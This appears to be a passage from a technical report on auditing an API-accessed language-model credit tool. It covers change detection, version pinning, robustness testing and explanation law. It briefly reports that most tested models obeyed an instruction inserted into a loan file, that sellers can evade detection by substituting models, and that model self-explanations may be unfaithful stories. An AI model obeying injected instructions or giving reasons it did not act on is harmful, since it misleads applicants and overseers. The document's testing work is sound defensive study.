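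Dima and colleagues showed how to tell models apart with fairly simple text statistics. They had each of five older OpenAI models write 2,000 invented reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets, and measured features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each feature's distribution between two sets of text. Testing many features makes false alarms more likely, and 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each of the 20 has to reach 0.25%. The approach needs no special access, but it does need a lot of text.

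Newer methods are far cheaper where the API allows them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a single letter and track the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and the method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned token probabilities, and OpenAI's newest models do not return them while reasoning.

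The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection* doesn't use probabilities. At a temperature near 0, a model nearly always gives the same first token, except on prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model tends to break such a tie. The auditor finds these "border inputs" by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to build a baseline, and later samples it again to check whether the same tokens appear.

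If k tokens are tied, and the auditor draws n₁ samples for the baseline and n₂ for the check, the chance of a false alarm on one input is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

When an unchanged model chooses between two tied tokens, the chance that one of the tokens seen in 50 baseline samples is missing from 10 new ones is about 0.2%. With only three new samples, the chance is 25%, which is too high for an alarm on a single missing token. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the differences between baseline and new samples over five inputs, with three samples each. Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 live endpoints, and the host's public changelog confirmed one of them.

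The method needs a temperature near 0 and a visible first token, and the leading closed models usually offer neither. The study also included only cheap endpoints, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so it provides no evidence about the models a bank's supplier would probably choose.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check, converts the ordinary answers it receives into vectors and compares their distribution with a stored baseline. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, version or level of compression at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it raised an alarm about one host, and the host confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. This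 sensitivity can also be a nuisance, since nearly every check of the model Kimi-K2 at another host registered a change. Checks of the same model on its maker's own service registered none.

### A weekly routine for the credit tool

For a leading closed model, the developer could combine KBF's factual questions with its own loan files. The questions cost little to run and can reveal a change of model. Running the loan files costs more, but it can also reveal a new filter or hidden instruction that changes credit decisions.

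KBF's stored answers remain fairly reliable over time. All 16 models still matched their baselines after seven weeks, as did 10 of the 11 that Fang and colleagues retested after 179 days. The exception was GLM-5, whose disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. The questions don't detect every change to a model, since they flagged none of nine compressed versions.

For the loan files, *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of drift between two versions of a system:

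D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the old and new versions' outcomes for case x. Some drift may be an improvement, so a value above zero shows which cases to inspect but is not in itself a failure. The measure does not detect changes in the model's reasons when the decision stays the same.

Since the credit tool may give different decisions on repeated runs even when nothing has changed, the routine has to allow for ordinary variation:

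1. Before launch, prepare about 450 factual questions (Fang and colleagues kept 453 for Claude Fable 5.1) and select 300 past loan files, including plenty of close calls. Run each file ten times and store its most frequent decision.
2. Measure how often single runs depart from the stored decisions. Suppose this happens 2% of the time, or about 6 files in 300.
3. Each week, send every question and file once, using the live account, instruction and settings.
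4. Raise an alarm if 13 or more files depart from their stored decisions, or if the factual questions fail KBF's test.
5. After an alarm, repeat the run. If the result persists, treat the model as a new one and redo the original tests.

With these numbers, an unchanged model would reach 13 departures in about 0.8% of weeks, or about one false alarm every two years. If a change to the model raised the departure rate from 2% to 6%, a single weekly run would detect it about nine times in ten.

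If a developer runs KBF's questions weekly, its usual cutoff of 0.05 could produce two or three false alarms a year. Fang and colleagues saw none in 44 retests of genuine models, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.001 would reduce the expected number to less than one in 19 years, if the answers are independent of each other. This should have little effect on detecting a complete replacement, which usually causes a large jump in disagreement.

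The questions would cost about $35 a year at the GPT-6 Astra price. If each file takes 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including reasoning, each weekly run of the files costs $24 at the prices Fang and colleagues recorded for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The weekly runs would then cost about $1,250 a year, plus $240 for the baseline. These are small amounts for a product used to decide on loans.

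Weekly runs can miss a fault that lasts two days. Sending about 43 of the files each day costs the same and would reveal a severe fault sooner. The baseline should also include files from any groups the developer tested separately, because a change that affects only a few unusual applicants may never show up in the 300 files.

### Version pinning

Preventing changes is better than detecting them. Many model providers offer both an alias, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", which can point to newer versions over time, and a snapshot identifier, which is supposed to denote one fixed version. Pinning means that the tool always requests the snapshot. A developer who uses an alias implicitly accepts updates. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model.

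Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine model providers they examined expose dated or versioned identifiers. Only five document an identifier that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Although a co-author checked the evidence, only one person did the scoring, so another scorer might have judged a borderline case or two differently.

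Even when a developer pins a model version, the provider can still change the safety classifiers, hidden instructions, routing or hardware around the weights. Setting a seed or a temperature of 0, where the API allows it, reduces random variation but does not keep the same snapshot in place. A provider can also serve a different model under the same identifier. In January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B. It announced the change in its changelog, but the credit tool's code would have kept requesting the old name without an error.

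Abraham and Bucknall found that six of seven model hosts met three of their four disclosure criteria. The main gaps were in disclosing compression and upstream changes to the model. The developer can ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes. Pinning a model to a snapshot only postpones retesting, because snapshots expire.

Pinning the model version is still clearly worthwhile for a regulated product, because it prevents planned version changes until the retirement date and makes an unexpected alarm easier to interpret. With each credit decision, the developer should log the identifier it requested and any identifier the API returned, so it can later tell which decisions a change may have affected.

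### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Even with a pinned version and no alarms, the developer has only the provider's word that the snapshot is the model in the published evaluations. None of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* published information that would let an outsider confirm this. Tests of behaviour can't fully confirm it either. According to Zhu and colleagues, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that sellers can evade detection by compressing a model, mixing in a substitute at random or treating benchmark questions differently.

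Attested hardware offers stronger evidence. A chip with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software and weights it has loaded. It then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the evaluated model. The hash does not reveal the weights, so this could work for closed models. But someone trustworthy has to confirm which hash belongs to the evaluated model, and the signed hash has to cover the filters and hidden instructions as well as the weights. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

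In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The larger obstacle for the credit tool is that the model provider or host has to offer attestation, since a customer can't add it from outside.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and supplies a proof with each answer that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes a lot of computation. zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Leading models are probably much larger and may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before each decision. Even if the technique has improved a great deal since, proving every credit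 decision this way is unlikely to be practical.

Other schemes use less computation and check a sample of answers with the provider's help. In one, Token-DiFR, a checker with a trusted copy of the model reruns a request with the same random seed and compares the tokens. The developer cannot do this for a closed model, but an independent auditor with access to the weights could. For the credit tool, an auditor who reran a few hundred decisions each month would give much stronger evidence than the developer's own probes that the model answering is the one that was tested, as long as the provider could not predict which decisions the auditor would pick.

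## What robustness means and how to measure it by queries

Once the developer knows which model is answering, it can test how the credit tool copes with files that are messy, unusual or dishonest. Robustness means that the tool keeps behaving acceptably under such conditions, and the main measure of it here is the flip rate:

flip rate = Pr[f(t(x)) ≠ f(x)]

Here x is a file, f(x) is the tool's decision, and t is a change to the file that should not affect the decision, such as reordering the documents.

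### Accuracy, consistency and security

The flip rate compares the tool's decisions with each other, rather than with the right ones as accuracy does. A tool that declined everyone would never flip, but it would be useless to the bank. Models with similar flip rates can also lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of change to the prompt. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano, because Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another.

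Consistency between runs means that the model returns the same decision when the developer sends the same file twice. If the decisions differ, the difference reflects random variation in the model or the service. This variation matters to the applicant, and it also inflates every flip rate the developer measures.

Security concerns changes that someone chooses to get a particular decision. A spelling mistake in an applicant's notes tests robustness to error, while a sentence the applicant wrote to manipulate the model tests security. Computer scientists often call security in this sense "adversarial robustness", but it needs quite different evidence from robustness to error.

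### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together in Article 15. It will apply to credit-scoring tools from 2 December 2027, under an amending regulation from the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026). According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the provision, a high-risk system must:

- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle
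- come with instructions that declare its accuracy and the relevant metrics
- be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems
- resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities

Backup or fail-safe plans can make a system more robust. If the system keeps learning after release, the developer must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs to later decisions.

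In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) distinguish robustness, which concerns accidental disturbances, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate ones. On this reading, misspelled notes and unusual applicants fall under robustness, and a note written to manipulate the model falls under cybersecurity.

They also find several of the Article's terms unclear. "Perform consistently", for example, could mean that the tool's accuracy stays level from month to month, or that the same file always gets the same decision. A tool could easily do the first without the second. "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" also seem to set different standards, since a developer can nearly always make a tool a little more resilient. A later section takes up the legal question of what level counts as appropriate. The Article requires developers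 to declare accuracy figures but not robustness figures, so a bank that wants robustness figures may have to ask for them.

Article 15 applies to the whole system, but machine-learning researchers mostly measure models, so a good robustness score for the model is only indirect evidence that the credit tool is robust. European standards and Commission guidance should eventually settle some of these points. Until then, the developer has to choose an interpretation and record it with the test results.

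### Repeated runs

The simplest test is to send the same file several times. If the tool approves a file with probability p and otherwise refers it, two runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

This comes to 50% when p is 0.5, 32% when p is 0.8, and 2% when p is 0.99, so most disagreement comes from items where p is near 0.5. Experiments show the same pattern. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation between runs significantly affected token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grading model called Jev graded one set of answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of these verdicts were on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

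In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured this variation in current commercial models. The study covered seven models, each reached through two routes, for a total of 14 deployments. Each deployment received 70 prompts five times a day for two days, with the most repeatable settings it allowed. The models had to label whether a medical device's documents satisfied a given requirement.

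Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. Within a day, two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 4.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API, 8.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's, and 13.7% for GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day but changed one or two of them overnight, so a one-day test would have missed the variation. Turning reasoning down made the labels less stable in seven of the eight deployments where Suzuki could try it.

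Through Anthropic's API, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the passages it cited on 23 of the 70 prompts, more often than it changed its label, which it did on 11. Similarly, an applicant to the credit tool might get the same decision twice but with different reasons.

Part of this variation comes from how hosts run the models. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic. Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on a private server with software that removes this effect, and all 350 outputs matched. Without the software, the label changed on 5 of the 70 prompts. An API customer cannot choose this setting. Suzuki's company has an interest in the result because it built the private system that the paper compares with the commercial services. The prompts were also very long, so a shorter loan file may produce less variation.

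At GPT-6 Astra's rate, if a developer sent 300 loan files twice, unchanged, about 14 would get a different decision the second time. A developer that claimed that reordering the documents flips fewer than 1% of decisions would therefore fail its own test because of random variation alone.

Taking the majority of five runs would make the results more consistent. For a file with p = 0.8, two majority votes disagree about 11% of the time, compared with 32% for two single runs. Voting costs five times as much and doesn't reduce disagreement for a file with p = 0.5, but a file that evenly split should probably go to a credit officer anyway. The developer could program the tool to return "refer" whenever the five runs split three to two.

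### Rewordings that keep the meaning

A rewording test changes the form of a file without changing its meaning. The developer can reorder documents, write dates and amounts in another format, paraphrase the notes or add typing errors to them.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that rejected a loan application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same financial details in flawless English. A single pair of runs could differ by chance, but a model that did this regularly would disadvantage applicants who write in a second language.

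*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind, it recorded the largest fall in accuracy from any one change, then averaged these falls over the benchmarks. The table gives the averages in percentage points for the two commercial models tested, though newer models have since overtaken both.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
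|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Typing errors and spacing did the most damage, and these are common in real applications. Claude's low figure for paraphrases may understate their effect, because a language model wrote them and may have produced tidier text than people do. The developer would do better to collect alternative phrasings from old loan files. It should also test changes in combination, because in a test on one small open model, some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. Reasoning reduced Claude's average fall on the most damaging changes only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

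Romanou and colleagues also separate difficulty from sensitivity to wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not. The variance of Y over all questions and wordings splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) reflects questions that the model gets right or wrong however they are worded, and V(prompt) reflects answers that change with the wording. The developer can calculate both for decisions by setting Y to 1 for "approve". Suppose the tool approves half of all applications. For one application in ten, the decision depends on the wording, and the tool approves each of these in half of its wordings. The total variance is then 0.25, and V(prompt) is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 10% of the total. In *Brittlebench*, V(prompt) was more than 25% of the total for the two commercial models.

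*Brittlebench* ran each test only once, so V(prompt) also includes random variation between runs. The credit tool's developer can separate the effect of rewording from this variation by sending each file three times, twice unchanged and once reworded. If the two unchanged runs differ on 5% of files, and the reworded run differs from the first unchanged run on 7%, rewording accounts for about two percentage points. The developer would need about 2,200 files for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Running them would cost about $530 at the prices used earlier for the weekly checks.

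### Changes with a known right effect

For many borderline loan files, nobody can say for certain what the right decision is. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking how two answers relate to each other. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication: if two inputs stand in a certain relation, their outputs must stand in a certain relation too. Rewording is a special case, in which the outputs must match. Other relations specify a direction. For the credit tool, one might be

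income(x₂) > income(x₁), all else equal ⇒ f(x₂) ≥ f(x₁)

with the decisions ranked decline < refer < approve. Raising an applicant's income should never make the decision worse. The developer can check this on thousands of files without knowing the right decision for any of them.

Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests of 36 such relations on GPT-4 and two open models of the same period, and the models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average. But only about 60% of the 937 violations they examined by hand were real faults. Developers therefore need to check the flagged pairs by hand before they report a failure rate. The credit tool should produce fewer false alarms, because its answer is one of three words and changing a number in a form rarely has side effects. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that runs such tests through OpenAI's API and needs no labelled data.

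In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested decisions on loans, medical triage and grade appeals this way. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, and the rules require 680. They added an emotional story of hardship, which should leave the decision at "deny", and compared it with neutral text of the same length. In a separate test, they raised the score to 700, which should change the decision to "approve".

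Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions on the emotional and neutral versions in 194 of 6,734 pairs, or 2.9%. The differences went about equally in both directions, which suggests random variation more than sympathy. When the facts changed, the models gave the right new decision 82% of the time overall, and at least 97% in four of the financial and medical scenarios. The developer needs both results, because a tool that always declined would also be unaffected by hardship stories.

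*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two in one procedure. The tester sorts changes into meaningful ones, which should affect the output, and harmless ones, which should not, then runs a significance test on each change. The false positive rate is the share of harmless changes that the test flags, and the true positive rate is the share of meaningful changes that it flags. The ranking of models can depend on how many false positives the tester will accept.

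### How many files to test

The earlier calculation for 300 files works for any number n of independent files. If none of them fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". A limit of 0.1%, for example, takes 3,000 clean trials. Any failures raise the number of trials needed:

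| Failures found | Trials for an upper limit of 1% | Trials for an upper limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The developer should fix the number of trials in advance, because adding files until the result looks good produces a limit that is too low.

The trials must also be independent, and rewordings of the same file usually aren't. A borderline file may flip under several rewordings, while a clear-cut file flips under none. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, where m is the number of trials per file and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same file:

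design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the developer tests 500 files in 10 rewordings each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 5,000 trials are then about as informative as 5,000/5.5 ≈ 909 independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.33%, whereas treating the trials as independent would give 0.06%.

If no trial fails, the developer cannot estimate ρ from the results and has to estimate it from an earlier test that did produce failures. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count only the files, which gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%. The same limit applies to the share of applicants whose decision would flip under at least one of the ten rewordings.

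Extra rewordings of the same file soon add little information. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of rewordings of 500 files would be equivalent to only 1,000 independent trials. A developer with plenty of old files should use more files and fewer rewordings. Testing 500 files in their original form and in ten rewordings each takes 5,500 calls, enough to test 2,750 files in their original form and in one rewording each.

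The same correction weakens Chun and Elkins's result, because their 6,734 pairs come from only nine scenarios. Even if the correlation within a scenario were as low as 0.1, nine scenarios could never provide more information than 90 independent trials. Their study is good evidence about those nine scenarios but much weaker evidence about loan decisions in general.

### Files unlike the test set

These limits are valid only if future files resemble the tested ones. A departure from this, called a distribution shift, can happen without any change in the model. For example, the bank might start lending to students, or a new type of employment contract might become common.

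A low flip rate on one kind of file may not carry over to another. In the public health study described above, depending on the dataset, the same kind of prompt change altered 15% to 38% of Mistral-7B's answers and 5% to 11% of Llama 3.1-8B's. Both are small, older models, but the gap between them suggests that the developer needs to measure how far results transfer.

Suppose the developer has shown that the model fails on at most 1% of familiar files, and 5% of next year's files are of a kind the developer never tested. If nothing is known about those files, the developer must allow for all of them failing, so the limit on the overall failure rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

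Car makers handle a similar problem by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a self-driving system should work. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it practically impossible to describe a foundation model's whole range of inputs this way. A loan tool's range is much smaller, so the developer can list the permitted languages, currencies, income types and file lengths, and test each of them, along with files that have missing pages.

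Ordinary code can then check every incoming file against the list and send anything outside it to a credit officer before the file reaches the model. To test how the tool handles unfamiliar cases that pass this check, the developer can write and revise the instruction without using files from one group, such as self-employed applicants, and keep those files only for testing. If the flip rate is much higher for that group than for the others, the tool probably handles other new groups badly too.

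### Attackers who search for failures

In an adversarial test, the testers try to cause a failure. In a simple one by Chun and Elkins, seven of eight models followed an inserted instruction that contradicted the rules and reversed the decision. Hardship stories had barely affected the same models, and a small pilot with stronger stories written by a language model also found no meaningful shift. A tool that ignores emotional appeals almost completely can therefore still be easy to manipulate with an inserted instruction.

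The 1% limit from 300 independent files and the 0.33% limit from 5,000 correlated trials do not apply to an attacker, because both describe averages over ordinary files and an attacker needs only one file that fails. Suppose one possible note in 100,000 would turn a "decline" into an "approve". A random sample of 300 notes has about a 0.3% chance of containing one, so the test would almost certainly find none. But an applicant who can experiment with the same public model may find such a note and share it. Next month's applications would then no longer resemble the sample, because applicants had adapted them to the tool.

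Testing more random files doesn't solve this problem. An adversarial test's value as evidence depends on how hard the testers tried, so the developer should record their skill, access, time, number of attempts and success rate. A week of failed attempts by skilled testers is better evidence of robustness than an hour of failed attempts by beginners, but no formula converts either result into an upper limit. After adding a defence, the developer also has to repeat the test with testers who know about the defence, because real attackers will adapt too.

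### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee something about an attacker using only queries. Cohen and colleagues published the best-known version, for image classifiers, in 2019. They add random noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than the following radius can alter the most common answer:

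R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, p_B is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The radius measures the total size of the change over all pixels. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64.

Large radii require many samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.97, which gives a radius of 0.94. Reaching a radius of 2.0 would take about 100,000 copies that all get the same answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input and proposes ways to use fewer, though its guarantee covers only changes to images.

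Text needs a different kind of noise, because one cannot add a small number to a word. A simple version hides each word at random with probability β. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them are hidden in a share βʳ of the copies, and those copies look the same as before the attack. The attack can therefore lower the probability of the most common answer by at most 1 − βʳ, and that answer keeps its majority as long as

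p_A − (1 − βʳ) > 1/2

With p_A = 0.99 and β = 0.9, this holds for up to six replaced words. But the model then has to make its prediction with 90% of the words hidden. If only half are hidden, the guarantee doesn't cover even one replaced word.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) computed certificates for language models with several kinds of noise, including random replacement. For a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens. The paper describes its certified limits as relatively close to an estimate of how much a text can change before a human reader would see a different meaning. On short requests, a couple of tokens may be most of what any method could guarantee. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to backdoors, but its method also adds noise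 to the model's parameters, so an API customer cannot use it.

The guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The answer from a single call may still flip after one changed word, so the credit tool would have to take the vote on every application to benefit. At about $0.08 per call, 10,000 copies would cost about $800 per applicant.

A certificate covers small changes to a particular text, so it would help against an attacker who could alter a few words of an honest free-text note. But a dishonest applicant writes the whole note, so for the credit tool, smoothing is more useful for showing how far the decision depends on a few words than for defending against manipulation.

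### Testing the whole product

The application the bank uses can be more or less robust than the underlying model. Mock and colleagues argue that developers should set and test requirements for the application, as they already do with conventional software. For the credit tool, this means testing the whole process, from the documents as they arrive from the bank to the decision the applicant receives.

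Retrieved material can make a product behave worse than its model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under written policies, together with three similar past cases. When they changed only the recorded decisions on the past cases, from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. Telling the model to disregard recorded decisions reduced the effect to 29 points.

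Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the decisions recorded in past cases, but the facts of those cases affected their answers. With the decisions removed, cases that clearly deserved approval made both models 19 to 41 points less likely to approve the new request, probably because a mild complaint looks weaker next to a serious one. The effects would be smaller on clear-cut requests, but a test without the past cases would not have revealed them.

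If the credit tool looks up past loans, the developer should run the same test with the bank's own records and check whether the tool's decisions are added to those records. If they are, one wrong decision could influence later ones. This resembles the feedback loop in Article 15, although it is unclear whether adding records counts as continuing to learn.

Other parts of the product can make it more robust. A few lines of ordinary code can check each "approve" against the bank's fixed limits, such as a minimum credit score, and send any conflict to a credit officer. A manipulative note may still mislead the model, but it cannot change the code. The developer should then report both the model's failures and the failures that get past the check. It should also count the honest applicants' files that the check stops, because those applicants wait longer.

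Human review is harder to test. The chance of a wrong final decision is

Pr(model wrong) × Pr(check misses it) × Pr(officer misses it)

where each of the last two probabilities applies only to the errors that have got that far. If the model is wrong on 3% of files, the check misses half of those errors, and the officer misses a fifth of the rest, 0.3% of files end in a wrong decision. But Suzuki notes that even experts tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and a plausible mistake is the kind most likely to get past the check. If officers miss four-fifths of those errors, the figure is 1.2%, even if their general record is excellent.

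The developer can measure this by working with the bank to plant wrong recommendations among old files that officers review as an exercise. If the officers catch all of 60 planted errors, the upper limit on their miss rate is 5% by the rule of three. The limit should be higher if there are only a few officers, because answers from the same officer are not independent, just as answers to ten rewordings of one file are not.

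## What counts as an explanation, and when a remote one can be trusted

The credit tool returns a few sentences of reasons with every decision. The credit officer reads them when reviewing a recommendation, and an applicant may need them to challenge a refusal. These reasons make the tool look explainable, but people use that word in at least four senses.

### Four things called explainability

In its most demanding sense, explainability means understanding how the model works, such as which internal computations led it to answer "decline" for a particular file. This requires white-box access, and even the weights are not enough, because a language model's billions of numbers specify it completely but do little to help anyone understand it (Schnurr 2025, *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*). The developer cannot offer this kind of explanation,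 and for a large model the provider mostly cannot either.

Instructions for use are a more limited kind of explanation. They describe to the bank what the tool does, how well it works, and how to read its answers. Reasons for one decision show a refused applicant which facts in the file led to the refusal.

Researchers call the reasons a language model gives for its own answer a self-explanation. A self-explanation is faithful if it names what influenced the answer. Otherwise it is only a plausible story, a set of reasons that would make sense of the answer. For example, a model that refuses a loan application could write "Your existing debts are high for your income" even if the debts had no effect on its answer, because that reason fits many refused applicants.

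| Kind of explanation | Who needs it | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Insight into the model's workings | Researchers and auditors | White-box access, and methods that are still immature for large models |
| Instructions for use | The bank's staff | Test results and the model provider's documents |
| Reasons for one decision | The applicant | Evidence of what changed the decision, much of which queries can supply |
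| Plausible story | Nobody, but anyone may receive one | Only the file and the decision |

### Instructions for the bank

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this article, like Article 15, applies to credit-scoring tools only from December 2027. The developer complies mainly by providing written instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks.

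Schnurr distinguishes understanding how a system works in general from understanding why it produced a particular output. He argues that good general information can usually satisfy Article 13, and that guidance for particular fields could require more where needed. This reading would suit an API customer because it requires documents and test results but no access to the weights. It is one scholar's proposal, though, from a project with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and several other organisations, including two regulators. The authorities could take a stricter view of credit.

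For the credit tool, useful instructions would include the flip rates from the developer's tests and the kinds of applicant the developer has not tested. They would also include a warning to credit officers that the model's reasons are generated text, not a record of how it reached the decision.

### Reasons for the applicant

In the EU, an applicant's right to reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

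The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

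The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company cannot refuse to explain a system just because it is complicated. The court added that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

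A developer with only API access can provide this last kind of explanation without seeing the model's weights, by running counterfactual tests, which change one element of an input and check whether the output changes. For example, the developer might find that a rejected applicant would have been approved with €300 less in monthly debt payments. However, the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", and a model's untested explanation of its own output may be only a plausible story.

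Having a credit officer sign each refusal may not exempt the bank from these rules. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The rules therefore probably still apply if the officer nearly always accepts the tool's "decline".

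A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. But the bank can't hand over the model's weights, because neither it nor the developer has them.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Schnurr reads this as covering the system's role in the procedure, but not why it produced its output. On that reading, the bank could explain that the tool recommended a refusal and that an officer checked the recommendation against the lending rules. But if the officer simply followed the tool, it is hard to see how the bank could describe the main elements of the decision without giving the tool's reasons.

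Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions in which a person plays a real part. It has probably applied since 2 August 2026, because the July amendments did not change it and, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations that the amendments do not address keep their original dates. The date is not certain, because the rules that classify a credit tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

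In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must still give specific reasons when they use algorithms too complex to explain. It added in a 2023 circular that a lender cannot pick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one.

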